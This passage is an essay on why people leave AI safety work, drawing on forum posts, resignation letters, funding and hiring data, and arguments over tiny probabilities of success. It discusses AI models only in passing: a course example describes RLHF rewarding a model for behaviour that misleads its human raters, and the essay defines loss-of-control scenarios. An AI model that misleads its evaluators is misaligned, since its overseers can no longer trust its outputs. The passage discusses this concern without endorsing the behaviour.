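# Exit and deconversion accounts of people leaving AI safety work

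## What an exit account is, and what can change when someone leaves

People who work on AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some do technical research, some write policy, and others run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Many work at companies that build AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while others work in universities, at non-profits, or alone on a grant. Some later leave, and some of those who do explain why in public. An exit account is a person's own story of why they left AI safety work or an AI safety job, and an entry account is the story of how they came to the field.

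Much of the field developed around existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people outside the field also give that risk some weight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced systems. Official language is more restrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a "loss of control scenario", in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, but its glossary has no entry for existential risk.

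Alignment research is the part of AI safety in which people try to make AI systems pursue what humans intend. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that nobody can write down a formal definition of "helpful", but people can rate how helpful an answer is, and all the leading companies now rely on this. RLHF also makes a model a better product, which puts it close to capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the motive. People who leave often argue about whether a given project counts as alignment or capabilities work.

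Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Its members talk on the EA Forum, which overlaps heavily with LessWrong, an older site for people interested in reasoning and AI. Most public exit accounts have appeared on one of these two sites. But plenty of people in the field keep some distance from both EA and LessWrong. Irpan (2024), explaining a switch into AI safety, separates the research field from the community around it and complains that critics often attack the community while believing they have attacked the field. Irpan had no LessWrong account and knew the site from posts that other people sent. Someone in that position could leave the community without leaving the work, or the reverse.

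Deconversion, a term from the study of religion, is the most complete kind of exit. It means giving up a belief around which one had organised work or life, in this case the belief that AI poses an existential risk worth working on. Using the term doesn't imply that AI safety is a religion. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, starts from four features that the scholar John Barbour found in the autobiographies of people who had lost their faith: intellectual doubt, moral criticism of the group's way of life, emotional suffering, and leaving the community. Streib and a colleague added a fifth, the loss of specific religious experiences, which has no obvious counterpart in AI safety.

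The comparison is useful because these scholars had to distinguish losing belief from losing membership. Streib's list of exits includes a "privatizing exit", in which a person leaves the organisation but continues to believe privately. In a 2008 survey, 46.7 percent of Americans who had left organised religion still described themselves as spiritual people, compared with 16.7 percent of Germans who had left. In *Disaffiliation*, Brinkerhoff and Burke (1980) had already classified people on two separate scales, loss of religiosity and abandonment of communal identity. Combining the scales gives four positions: the full member, the full apostate, the unbeliever who stays and the believer who leaves. AI safety has people in all four, though two scales are too few to describe them.

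### Four things that can change

People who do AI safety work for the usual reasons believe that the risk is serious and that the work reduces it. They are also able and willing to do the work and, if they have an employer, they trust it to behave acceptably. An exit can start when any of these changes.

People who leave AI safety work may have lost some or all of their belief in the risk, as outsiders often assume, or they may have stopped believing in the work. The researcher Matthew Barnett, for example, became less worried about the risk because language models behaved better than expected. Rice's *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes objections of both kinds. One is that AI may be safe by default, which would leave little to prevent. Another is that nobody may be able to work out how to influence the long-term future, which would make the research useless even if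 the danger were as great as ever. Rice thinks every objection is weak except opportunity cost, the possibility that some other cause deserves the effort more. Someone could leave for that reason without changing their estimate of the danger.

Changes in a person's ability or willingness to do the work are more mundane. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) gave up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. The funding was gone, and rmoehn did not want to patch the gaps and try again. But rmoehn urged readers to stay in the full title, and still hoped to reduce existential risk in another way, such as by earning money to donate.

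People can lose trust in their employer and still fear AI as much as before. New York Magazine interviewed eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. Their reasons for leaving ranged from fear of losing control of the technology to objections to military contracts. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on those interviews, 不懂经 (2026) observes that they had all known about the danger from the start, and some had joined because of it, but they had lost confidence in the companies and the people running them. The same month, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, appealed to staff of the leading AI companies to resign and join the effort to make AI safer.

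The table sets out four people who differ on these points.

| Person | Thinks the risk is serious | Thinks the work reduces it | Can and wants to do the work | Trusts the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves while still afraid | Yes | Often yes | No, if money or energy has run out | May have no employer, or may have lost trust in one |
| Stays while doubting | Yes | Unsure | Yes | Enough to stay |
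| Joins a company building AI while still worried | Yes | Yes, from the inside | Yes | Yes, at the start |
| Stops believing and leaves | No | No, since there is little left to reduce | No longer wants to | Possibly as much as before |

The bottom row shows that the columns are not fully independent. Somebody who stops believing in the risk also loses most of the reason for the work, but a researcher can conclude that the work is hopeless and still believe in the risk, even fear it more than before.

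Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, comes close to the person who stays while doubting, because he doubts whether the work will succeed in time. Nolan reports that Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger also says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one. Someone who had stopped believing in the risk but kept a safety job would be a clearer case, but such people have good reasons to keep quiet, so there are probably more of them in the field than are publicly known.

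Some people who worry about AI go to work for companies building it, and some have founded one. According to The Decoder, former OpenAI safety researchers started Anthropic after leaving over safety concerns. Anthropic now trains some of the most capable models in the world, and staff there argue that rivals would build the same thing less responsibly. Whether or not they are right, a move into an AI company is poor evidence that the person has stopped worrying.

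### Why headlines run these cases together

Several people left AI companies in one week of February 2026, and news outlets reported the departures as a single story. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reported that top researchers were quitting OpenAI and Anthropic with warnings about risk, and described them as the people who had been building the safety guardrails. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent figures "loud quitting". CNN (2026) ran a similar piece, but with enough detail for readers to tell the individual departures apart.

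Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was about a company exploiting what users had confided to a chatbot, so it concerns trust in an employer and has little to do with extinction. Two co-founders of xAI left within a day of each other. CNN could not establish why, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode", alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee. She calls the allegation false, and the company denies that her dismissal had anything to do with concerns she had raised.

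Of these five people, only Hitzig gave a reason specific enough to match to one column of the table. A reporter on deadline has a name, a company, a job title and a date, none of which shows which belief has changed. Job titles can also mislead. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a further round of such stories, but he had worked on training models, which is capabilities work. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called Coxon a "whistleblower", a word that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses only for people who disclose illegal or unethical activity inside their organisation.

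Chryssides observes in *Moving Out*, a chapter on people who leave new religious movements, that loud and hostile ex-members draw most of the media's attention but are only one type among several. AI safety very likely has the same problem. The press will cover a researcher who accuses a famous company of recklessness, but not one who, like rmoehn, runs out of grant money in southern Japan and wishes everybody well. Anyone who knew the subject only from the press would overestimate how often people leave in anger at an employer, and would hardly know that some leave because they are tired, broke or no longer convinced.

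### The kinds of document

Forum posts are usually the fullest source. People write them for readers who share their vocabulary and can check the story, so the posts tend to include a chronology, a lot of self-criticism and some advice for people staying in the field. rmoehn's post includes a diagram of what independent research requires and a dated list of projects from four years.

Forum authors can also revise their accounts, which both helps and hinders anyone trying to establish why they left. Two weeks after posting, rmoehn added that the biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs before learning the basics of machine learning. By December 2020, rmoehn thought that starting with projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area. The diagnosis had changed in nine months, although the facts of the exit had not. Another late addition to the timeline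 shows that the exit announced in March was not a complete break, since rmoehn coordinated applications from October 2020 to January 2021 for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams.

Resignation letters are shorter and vaguer. People write them in their last days at a company, for both colleagues and strangers, and often post them on social media. In a two-page letter with footnotes, Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises" beyond AI and constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but hardly mentioned particular events at Anthropic. Such letters carry so much weight partly because their writers could say little earlier. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening the rules on what staff could publish or post online around 2022. People may still not be free to speak after they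 leave because, as 不懂经 notes, a company may let them keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to disparage it.

An essay gives the author more room, and the author usually has a case to make. Hitzig announced the OpenAI resignation in a New York Times essay and used it to compare the company's path with Facebook's, so it is more useful for judging OpenAI than for learning how Hitzig's own views developed. Essays on personal blogs are often more introspective, but they can appear years after the exit, when knowing how things turned out may affect how the author remembers the decision.

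In an interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and the people who answer them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, gives an unusually candid account of how this can affect the results. The interviewer approached only people who already accepted, at least in part, that AI is an existential risk. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, and nobody from the institute was available to respond. Most interviews were written up one to four months later, and one a year later, so some opinions may have changed by then. But an interviewer can also press for details that someone writing a letter might leave out.

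In the comments under a forum post, readers ask for arguments that the author skipped, dispute the account of events, and sometimes offer help. When rmoehn republished the 2020 post on a personal site, it included advice to read the comments on LessWrong. Replies on social media serve similar purposes, and occasionally contain more than the account that prompted them. For example, Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in a reply to Coxon's post.

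## Leaving for lack of funding, jobs or energy

Some people leave AI safety work because they run out of money, can't find a job, or lose the energy to keep looking, even though they still think the danger is as serious as ever. Their accounts are useful for understanding how hard it can be to make a living in the field, but they are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### One researcher's four years

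In the March 2020 post, rmoehn described a loop that independent researchers depend on. Funding gives a researcher time to study and do research, which should produce results, and to get to know people who can vouch for the work. The researcher then uses those results and relationships to persuade somebody to pay for the next few months.

rmoehn spent four years trying to work in AI safety but had funding for only nine months, between January 2019 and January 2020. The money came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to invent RLHF. Before that, rmoehn had spent a year as a research student in Kagoshima, then worked part-time and used the remaining hours to write software that might persuade research organisations to hire him or her. rmoehn considered $5,000 a month a reasonable income, though it had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without income.

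rmoehn's results and relationships did not lead to another grant. rmoehn thought the results weren't obviously good enough to compel Christiano to keep paying. Applications to the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both failed, which rmoehn attributed to not having close enough relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers of rmoehn's potential.

After the money ran out, it also became harder for rmoehn to meet other researchers. AI Safety Camp accepted rmoehn for its 2020 event in Toronto and picked rmoehn's proposal for one of its research teams. The camp would have been a good way to meet people in the field, especially since rmoehn lived far from the research hubs and didn't want to move for family reasons. But rmoehn couldn't find the money to live on from March to May, when the camp took place.

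rmoehn also had only a bachelor's degree in computer science, from 2014, and knew less about mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, so months of the time that Christiano paid for went to catching up. In 2019 rmoehn was studying the basics of machine learning for the third time. rmoehn also wasted some time on what rmoehn calls "dawdling", and got this under control at the start of 2020, too late to help.

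rmoehn's later revisions of the diagnosis, from neglecting the basics to jumping between areas, concern different points in the loop. By December 2020 rmoehn wondered whether programming language theory, an existing interest, would have been a better choice than machine learning, which had merely seemed more relevant. In May 2021 rmoehn added that staying in one area would also have kept up relationships with the researchers in it. Nobody can check which of these changes would have worked. Spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics, for instance, would have left rmoehn with little to show a funder for two years, so other work would have had to pay for it.

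The attempt stopped in March 2020 for lack of money. Part-time work could have funded another try, but rmoehn didn't start again. After four years of doing "what I should do", rmoehn wanted to do something fun, which meant software, operations and perhaps management. So rmoehn left for lack of energy as well as money, and a grant in February 2020 might only have postponed the exit.

### Two years of retraining and no interview

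A software developer in Canada wrote a comparable postmortem in 2026, after trying to move into AI policy. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had first alarmed the developer. By early 2023, the developer was burnt out from coding and tired of feeling helpless about AI. Machine learning researchers and policymakers seemed to the developer to misunderstand each other, and the developer hoped to translate between them.

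The developer took a master's degree in international affairs on scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, and sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks. A summer internship in government gave the developer access to internal vacancies. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation connected with the International AI Safety Report that had a vacancy, but got no interviews. A year after the internship ended, the developer gave up, saying that even if persisting was a good idea, they no longer had the energy.

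Both had received plenty of encouragement. rmoehn's was more substantial, since Christiano paid for nine months and AI Safety Camp offered a place. The developer mostly got kind words. Doctoral students and officials said the developer sounded extremely well qualified, and some International AI Safety Report authors were encouraging on LinkedIn. The developer still struggles to reconcile this encouragement with the outcome.

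This is less puzzling given that most of the people who gave the encouragement had no job to offer and risked nothing by telling a stranger that they sounded qualified. An employer risks a salary and a good deal of a senior colleague's time. In late 2025, staff at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees relied most on references from trusted colleagues who had worked directly with the candidate, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

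For policy jobs, the people MATS interviewed also wanted direct experience of government, although few of the interviews covered such jobs. The developer had one summer of it, and had no good answer to a question on an application form about the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on. Location made the search harder, because Canada has few such jobs, and the developer thinks that cuts in public spending were foreseeable.

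Neither turned against the field. The developer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, and thinks many people will have to try and fail for others to succeed in helping with AI. That may well be true, but most of the burden falls on the people who fail.

### Not knowing whether the work is any good

rmoehn had another reason for preferring software. A developer can see whether a program works, which is satisfying, whereas research always left rmoehn doubting whether it was useful. More feedback would have helped, but to get it rmoehn would have had to buy time and build relationships, which leads straight back into the loop.

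More experienced researchers have the same trouble. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a 2022 LessWrong post, had heard from various researchers that less than six months of work is hard to judge and that one to two years is more realistic. The commenter also said that the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people have to work through about five years of bad ideas before they reach any that might be good. The commenter acknowledges that all this is second-hand, but if it is even roughly right, Christiano had barely enough time to judge rmoehn's work before deciding.

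The post is about what to tell people in the meantime. Its author was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment and had read another post as advising people to estimate their ability as researchers and do something else if they fell below some threshold. (One commenter objected that the earlier post gave no such blanket advice.) The author argued that people can improve, often by more than anyone expects, so a judgment of someone's ability after one year deserves little confidence. The author also suspected that constant hints about not being good enough were a big cause of burnout.

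One person who had already left disagreed. They wrote that they had been below the threshold and wished they had given up sooner. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and thought that pushing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer in the same way. They wanted career advice written purely for the reader's benefit, as it is for ordinary jobs, but weren't sure they would have believed a blunt warning.

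Another commenter in the same thread had received such a warning. At a workshop in 2015, a senior person told them that they probably weren't smart enough for alignment research, citing the mathematics they had avoided at school. By then the commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to keep trying, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted the mistake. The commenter added that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research, so it isn't clear that the warning was wrong. The thread is also a poor guide to how often such warnings are right, because anyone who believed one in 2015 had little reason to be reading LessWrong in 2022.

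Some commenters defended the filters, saying that medical schools and armies also turn away most candidates and that bad alignment work can do harm. One argued that searching for outliers makes sense if an exceptional researcher is worth a thousand good ones and nobody knows how to train exceptional researchers. That requires someone who can spot them early, but the people MATS interviewed three years later thought even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

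The 2022 post therefore seems to be right that early verdicts are unreliable, but that doesn't mean people should simply carry on. The person who wished they had left sooner was complaining about having tried for too long, and a time limit set in advance would reduce the time lost without anyone having to guess at the person's talent.

Motivation may be a better guide than ability. One commenter worried most about people who do the work out of vague obligation rather than excitement. Another replied that the obligation wasn't vague. If you believe the world will end unless somebody solves alignment, a day off feels like a betrayal, and if you also believe you aren't good enough to help, no amount of sacrifice will make that feeling go away. rmoehn spent years doing what one should do, which looks like a mild case of this.

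### An argument for ending suffering first

In a May 2024 EA Forum post, another person who had left AI safety work rejected that sense of obligation outright. They argued that the way to prevent the most future suffering may be to end one's own suffering first and then help others do the same. They still thought AI safety was a serious concern and weren't asking anyone to stop working on it.

The writer starts from a goal they believe effective altruists share, a future with no suffering and as much happiness as possible. They then claim, citing the Buddha and their own experience, that people can end their own suffering completely and permanently, perhaps within five to ten years, using methods others have developed over thousands of years. If this is true, the writer argues, putting AI safety first makes sense only if catastrophe is likely and fairly near, and further work is likely to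 prevent it. If the problem can't be solved in time, or solves itself, anyone who put off ending their suffering to work on it will have suffered for nothing. The writer doubts that the problem will solve itself, so the argument depends mainly on one person's work being likely to change little.

The factual claim is hard to accept on the evidence offered, because outsiders can't check someone's testimony that their suffering has ended for good. The writer's opening thought experiment also assumes certain success, but a newcomer might fail even if others have succeeded.

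The comparison also depends on numbers that the writer doesn't give. The writer argues that one person's work would lower the probability of catastrophe only slightly. The conclusion follows only if that slight reduction does less good, on average, than the person could do by ending suffering in themselves and in those they teach. A slight reduction could still do a lot of good because a catastrophe would be so bad. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. The writer doesn't estimate how many people one teacher could free from suffering.

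Shrinking *V* by counting only suffering and ignoring happiness would conflict with the writer's own preferences. Extinction would end suffering too, but the writer plainly prefers living without suffering to not living at all. If a life free of suffering has positive value, a catastrophe that prevents billions of such lives is a very large loss, unless it is no loss when people never come to exist. Some philosophers hold that view, but the writer doesn't argue for it.

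The writer also concedes that people can work on AI safety and on ending their own suffering at the same time, as the writer had done for years. This removes most of the case for leaving. The narrower point still holds that it makes little sense to be miserable for years for the sake of work that probably won't change the outcome, and several commenters in the 2022 thread would agree. Readers voted the post down to −8, and nobody commented on it.

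### Money and jobs in 2026

Someone in rmoehn's position today would have far more places to apply for a grant. As of 1 November, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covered thirteen main funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave about $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. But most of the big funders look for projects themselves, and only six of the thirteen take general applications.

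The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two funds that rejected rmoehn, closed in August 2026. One of the fund's managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders had arrived since 2017 and that the managers had other valuable things to do. Some of the grants they had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, had also created legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund. The fund had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, according to Manifund.

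EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and also takes applications from individuals. Its staff want to answer quickly because applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job.

BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, now makes far more small grants than any other funder in Manifund's guide. In September it took over a programme for people changing careers from Coefficient Giving, which had aimed to review proposals within six weeks. Manifund puts BlueDot's average decision time at 12 days. BlueDot's *Grants* page reports $5.3 million across 84 career transition grants, an average of about $63,000, which would last just over a year at rmoehn's $5,000 a month. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* page, applicants don't need to have produced any AI safety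 work or to show that they couldn't make the move without the money.

These grants make it easier to enter the loop, but they don't guarantee a job at the end. Funders have trouble turning money into jobs. In Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member writes that millions sit in an account when nobody is available to assess proposals. EA Funds thinks the real shortage is of organisations that can hire people and run projects.

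Existing AI safety organisations mostly want experienced staff. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers every role open on 17 June in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Of the 69 roles, 6 percent (about four) were open to people early in their careers, and 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Eight organisations are a small sample, and many jobs are never advertised publicly, although those tend to go to senior people or be filled through personal networks.

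The people MATS interviewed attribute the lack of junior jobs to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations pick people who need little supervision, and the juniors they turn away don't get the experience that would make them senior. AI is making this worse. Juniors often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

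Newcomers therefore compete for fellowships, which give them a mentor who can later act as a reference. The pay is decent. For autumn 2026, MATS offered housing, meals and travel on top of $5,000 a month, the figure rmoehn had settled on in 2020. But few applicants are accepted. MATS took 33 percent in summer 2022. For summer 2026, its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7 percent. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, which would have suited the Canadian developer, 17 received an offer from the programme, just under 4 percent. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the organisers of another fellowship put their rate at about 3.5 percent and acknowledge that such figures can be demotivating.

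Applicants also face low odds outside AI safety. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) gives the example of Deel, a payroll company that hired about 0.2 percent of its applicants in 2025. But people can apply for many ordinary jobs in the time that one fellowship application takes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records its author's unsuccessful application to MATS, which took 22 hours, including 13 on questions from particular mentors and three on a work test.

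Rejected applicants often learn little about why they failed. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on letters from more than 20 organisations, collected in August and September 2026 by an author who had been rejected several times. Almost all the letters advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already taken its courses. A few contained almost no feedback, but others were much better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and one person who reached the third stage at MATS got long comments, largely written by a language model, on their work test. The author believes that repeated rejection drives people out of AI safety altogether. That is plausible, but it is based on the author's own experience and conversations with colleagues,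 and nobody seems to have followed the rejected applicants to find out.

People can also come back by another route, as rmoehn appears to have done through Ashgro. In 2020 rmoehn was looking for remote work that involved operations and, ideally, helped to reduce existential risk. Ashgro offers remote work and handles accounting, grants and staff matters for AI safety projects so that researchers don't have to. Under one of its job adverts, rmoehn later pointed readers to a list of projects that "we're sponsoring".

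## Deciding that one's own belief was poorly founded

Other people turn away from AI safety because they stop trusting how they came to believe in the risk. They may have learned nothing new about AI, unlike those who changed their minds when language models behaved better than expected. They notice that they wanted the belief to be true, or had mostly heard one side, and they become less confident. Many who have written about this never had a job in AI safety, but had considered one or belonged to an EA group where others were planning to take one.

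One person trained in mathematics and computer science had expected AI safety work to be a good fit. In an EA Forum post, they attributed most of their former belief to three biases.

The author attributed the belief partly to motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes steer them towards a conclusion. The author's skills already offered money, fun, respect and power, so the only thing left to want was cosmic significance. AI safety offered this because the author's work might make the difference between a lifeless universe and a happy one. Gaining so much from the belief left the author with little incentive to check it.

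The author also thought that ordinary language had misled them. A "self-driving car" sounds like a cab driver, who means well and copes with surprises. A "pre-driven car" sounds more like a bridge, which does what its engineers built it to do and fails badly in conditions they didn't foresee. Similarly, a network that "learned to recognize objects" becomes a fitted model whose classifications closely match labels people supplied. The author had found no argument for AI risk that was still convincing when reworded this way.

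This is a useful exercise, but it removes less than the author believed. In 2022 a data scientist in Finland made a similar complaint about an introductory AI safety course, whose reading guide described a model as learning to "deceive" the people rating it. The course's designer agreed, and wrote instead that the model had learned behaviour that misled its evaluator, and that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time. The worry remained, because if developers reward whatever human raters approve of, they will also reward behaviour that fools the raters, whether or not the model intends anything.

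The third bias was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figures one has in mind at the start. Effective altruists write the number of people who could live in the future as a power of ten, alongside counts of atoms and stars, so an enormous figure looks natural. They write probabilities as percentages, so a tiny one needs a long row of zeros and looks absurd. The author expected this to make people overestimate the chance of unlikely disasters, and therefore the value of preventing them. Consistent with this, a commenter on a later post noticed that many people put existential risk from AI at about 5 percent and hardly anyone says 0.1 or 0.001 percent, although such uncertain estimates ought to differ by orders of magnitude. The commenter suspected that people who say 5 percent often just mean "can't rule it out".

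The writer who described the three biases thought there was a good argument for a much lower estimate, with AI safety work having a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰ of being effective, but called their draft defence of it very rough.

### What a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ would mean

The expected value of a piece of work is its chance of success multiplied by the good it would do if it succeeded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁵² future lives if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains on computers. The table multiplies each of four possible chances of preventing extinction by that number and, separately, by the 8 billion people alive today.

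| Chance that the work prevents extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10⁵² future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 8,000 | 10⁴⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00000008 | 10³⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Anyone who counts only people alive now can dismiss the work at probabilities far higher than 10⁻⁵⁰, since a one-in-ten-billion chance of success saves less than one life on average. The exact probability matters to someone who accepts Bostrom's estimate. For them, 10⁻⁵⁰ means 100 lives, a poor return for a field whose largest funder gave about $409 million in 2025, but 10⁻⁴⁷ means 100,000 lives at about $4,000 each, which is a bargain. A sceptic who accepts the estimate therefore needs to know which probability is right.

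The journalist Dylan Matthews had objected to Bostrom's side of the argument because he doubted that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁷ from one of 10⁻⁶⁶. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander replied that people could rule out 10⁻⁶⁶, because almost nothing they argue about is that unlikely. To show how small it is, he imagined an AI researcher who is picked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all at a particular moment. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time running, and the 2016 presidential election is a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, or 10⁻⁵⁰ without the terrorists.

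A number this small needs as much defence as a very large one, because it is also a claim to near certainty. Someone who gives safety work a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of succeeding is as sure that it will fail as that a fair coin won't land heads 166 times in a row. They could justify that figure by showing that the work must overcome fifty independent obstacles and has only a one in ten chance of overcoming each. But they would also have to be almost that sure of their own reasoning. If there is a one in a million chance that their argument contains a mistake, and the work would then have a one in a million chance of succeeding, the overall chance is at least 10⁻¹², which is 10³⁸ times the original figure.

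Some people defend very low probabilities. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* quotes an opponent, a firm atheist, who would still put the chance of changing their mind after long deliberation above 10⁻²⁰. The essayist takes this as a sign that people who worry about AI are thinking like theologians, but it seems more like ordinary caution about conclusions reached by argument.

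A better way to resist astronomical numbers is to assume that the probability falls as the promised benefit rises. One EA Forum commenter proposed a power law, in which the probability of a benefit of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^(1+α), with α above zero. Under this law, each further factor of ten in *x* adds less to the expected value than the one before only if α is greater than 1. The commenter concluded that astronomical benefits add almost nothing whenever α is above zero, because multiplying the probability by *x* gives 1/*x*^α, which shrinks as *x* grows. But this overlooks that there are far more possible values between 10⁵¹ and 10⁵² than between 10 and 100. The sceptic would need evidence about α, which people could at least look for.

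Few people in the field seem to rely on tiny probabilities. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, they gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. One reader of the post about the three biases entirely rejected the argument from astronomical numbers of future people, but still considered many safety projects top priorities because most moral views count extinction as bad.

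Brennan's figures are for the danger, however, whereas 10⁻⁵⁰ was for the chance that the work helps. A forum commenter explained that the two can differ because any argument that a superintelligent AI would outwit every precaution is also an argument that safety research will fail. The work is worth doing only if the danger is both real and avoidable in the same scenario. That is a good reason to put the chance of success below the chance of disaster, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 10⁻⁵⁰.

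### Neither convinced nor able to say why not

The data scientist who objected to "deceive" never reached a conclusion. She had a master's degree with a focus on machine learning, built AI systems for a living and helped to organise EA Finland. For years she avoided forming a view about AI risk, first by saying she knew too little about it and then by deciding she wasn't talented enough to work on it. Other dangers, such as a disease escaping from a laboratory, seemed much more likely to her. Then she noticed, with some alarm, that she found existential risks plausible only in fields she knew nothing about.

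In 2021 she set out to settle the question. She read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found parts of it so strange that she took the risk less seriously afterwards. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which persuaded her that people could study the problem sensibly, though the research still seemed far from practical use. Then she took the course. By the end she could explain why a highly intelligent system wouldn't automatically share human values. She could also explain what was wrong with her university's teaching material, which suggested that such a system would understand what people really meant. But she was fairly sure that deep learning alone wouldn't produce human-level AI, and she couldn't see why people in the field thought safe AI was possible.

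She also tried to find out what had convinced everyone else. Her friends most often said they had always known the subject was important and had started reading for that reason. Three people on the course who already had a background in machine learning all named *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off. Nielsen (2023) also found the question harder than it looked, and in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* describes setting aside a few weeks to decide what to think and needing several months.

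The difficulties she faced were largely social. When she disagreed with friends, they sent her links, and some gave up on the discussion if she still disagreed after reading them. She began to talk in what she called an "AI safety compatible" mode, using the right slang and speaking of what "we" should work on. This got her through conversations but made it harder to examine her own intuitions. She thought that if AI risk wasn't a priority, EA's methods had produced a huge mistake, and she might have to leave a movement she liked.

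Eventually she asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped looking into AI safety and assumed it wasn't important. They talked for a few hours and said yes. They also wanted her to stay in the group, at least unless she started working against AI safety. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came from herself. Her friends had sounded less worried about it than she was, which suggests she could have asked them years earlier.

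Another member of a local EA group had stopped taking part altogether, partly because their friends' concern about AI had come to remind them of a cult. This member had asked someone in AI safety research why that person's organisation didn't publish in scientific journals. Among other reasons, the person said that publishing would be dangerous and that scientists wouldn't understand the research.

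### Secrecy and short forecasts

Jessica Taylor saw this kind of secrecy as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked from 2015 to 2017 after choosing it over a job at Google. She describes those years in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which also covers the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.

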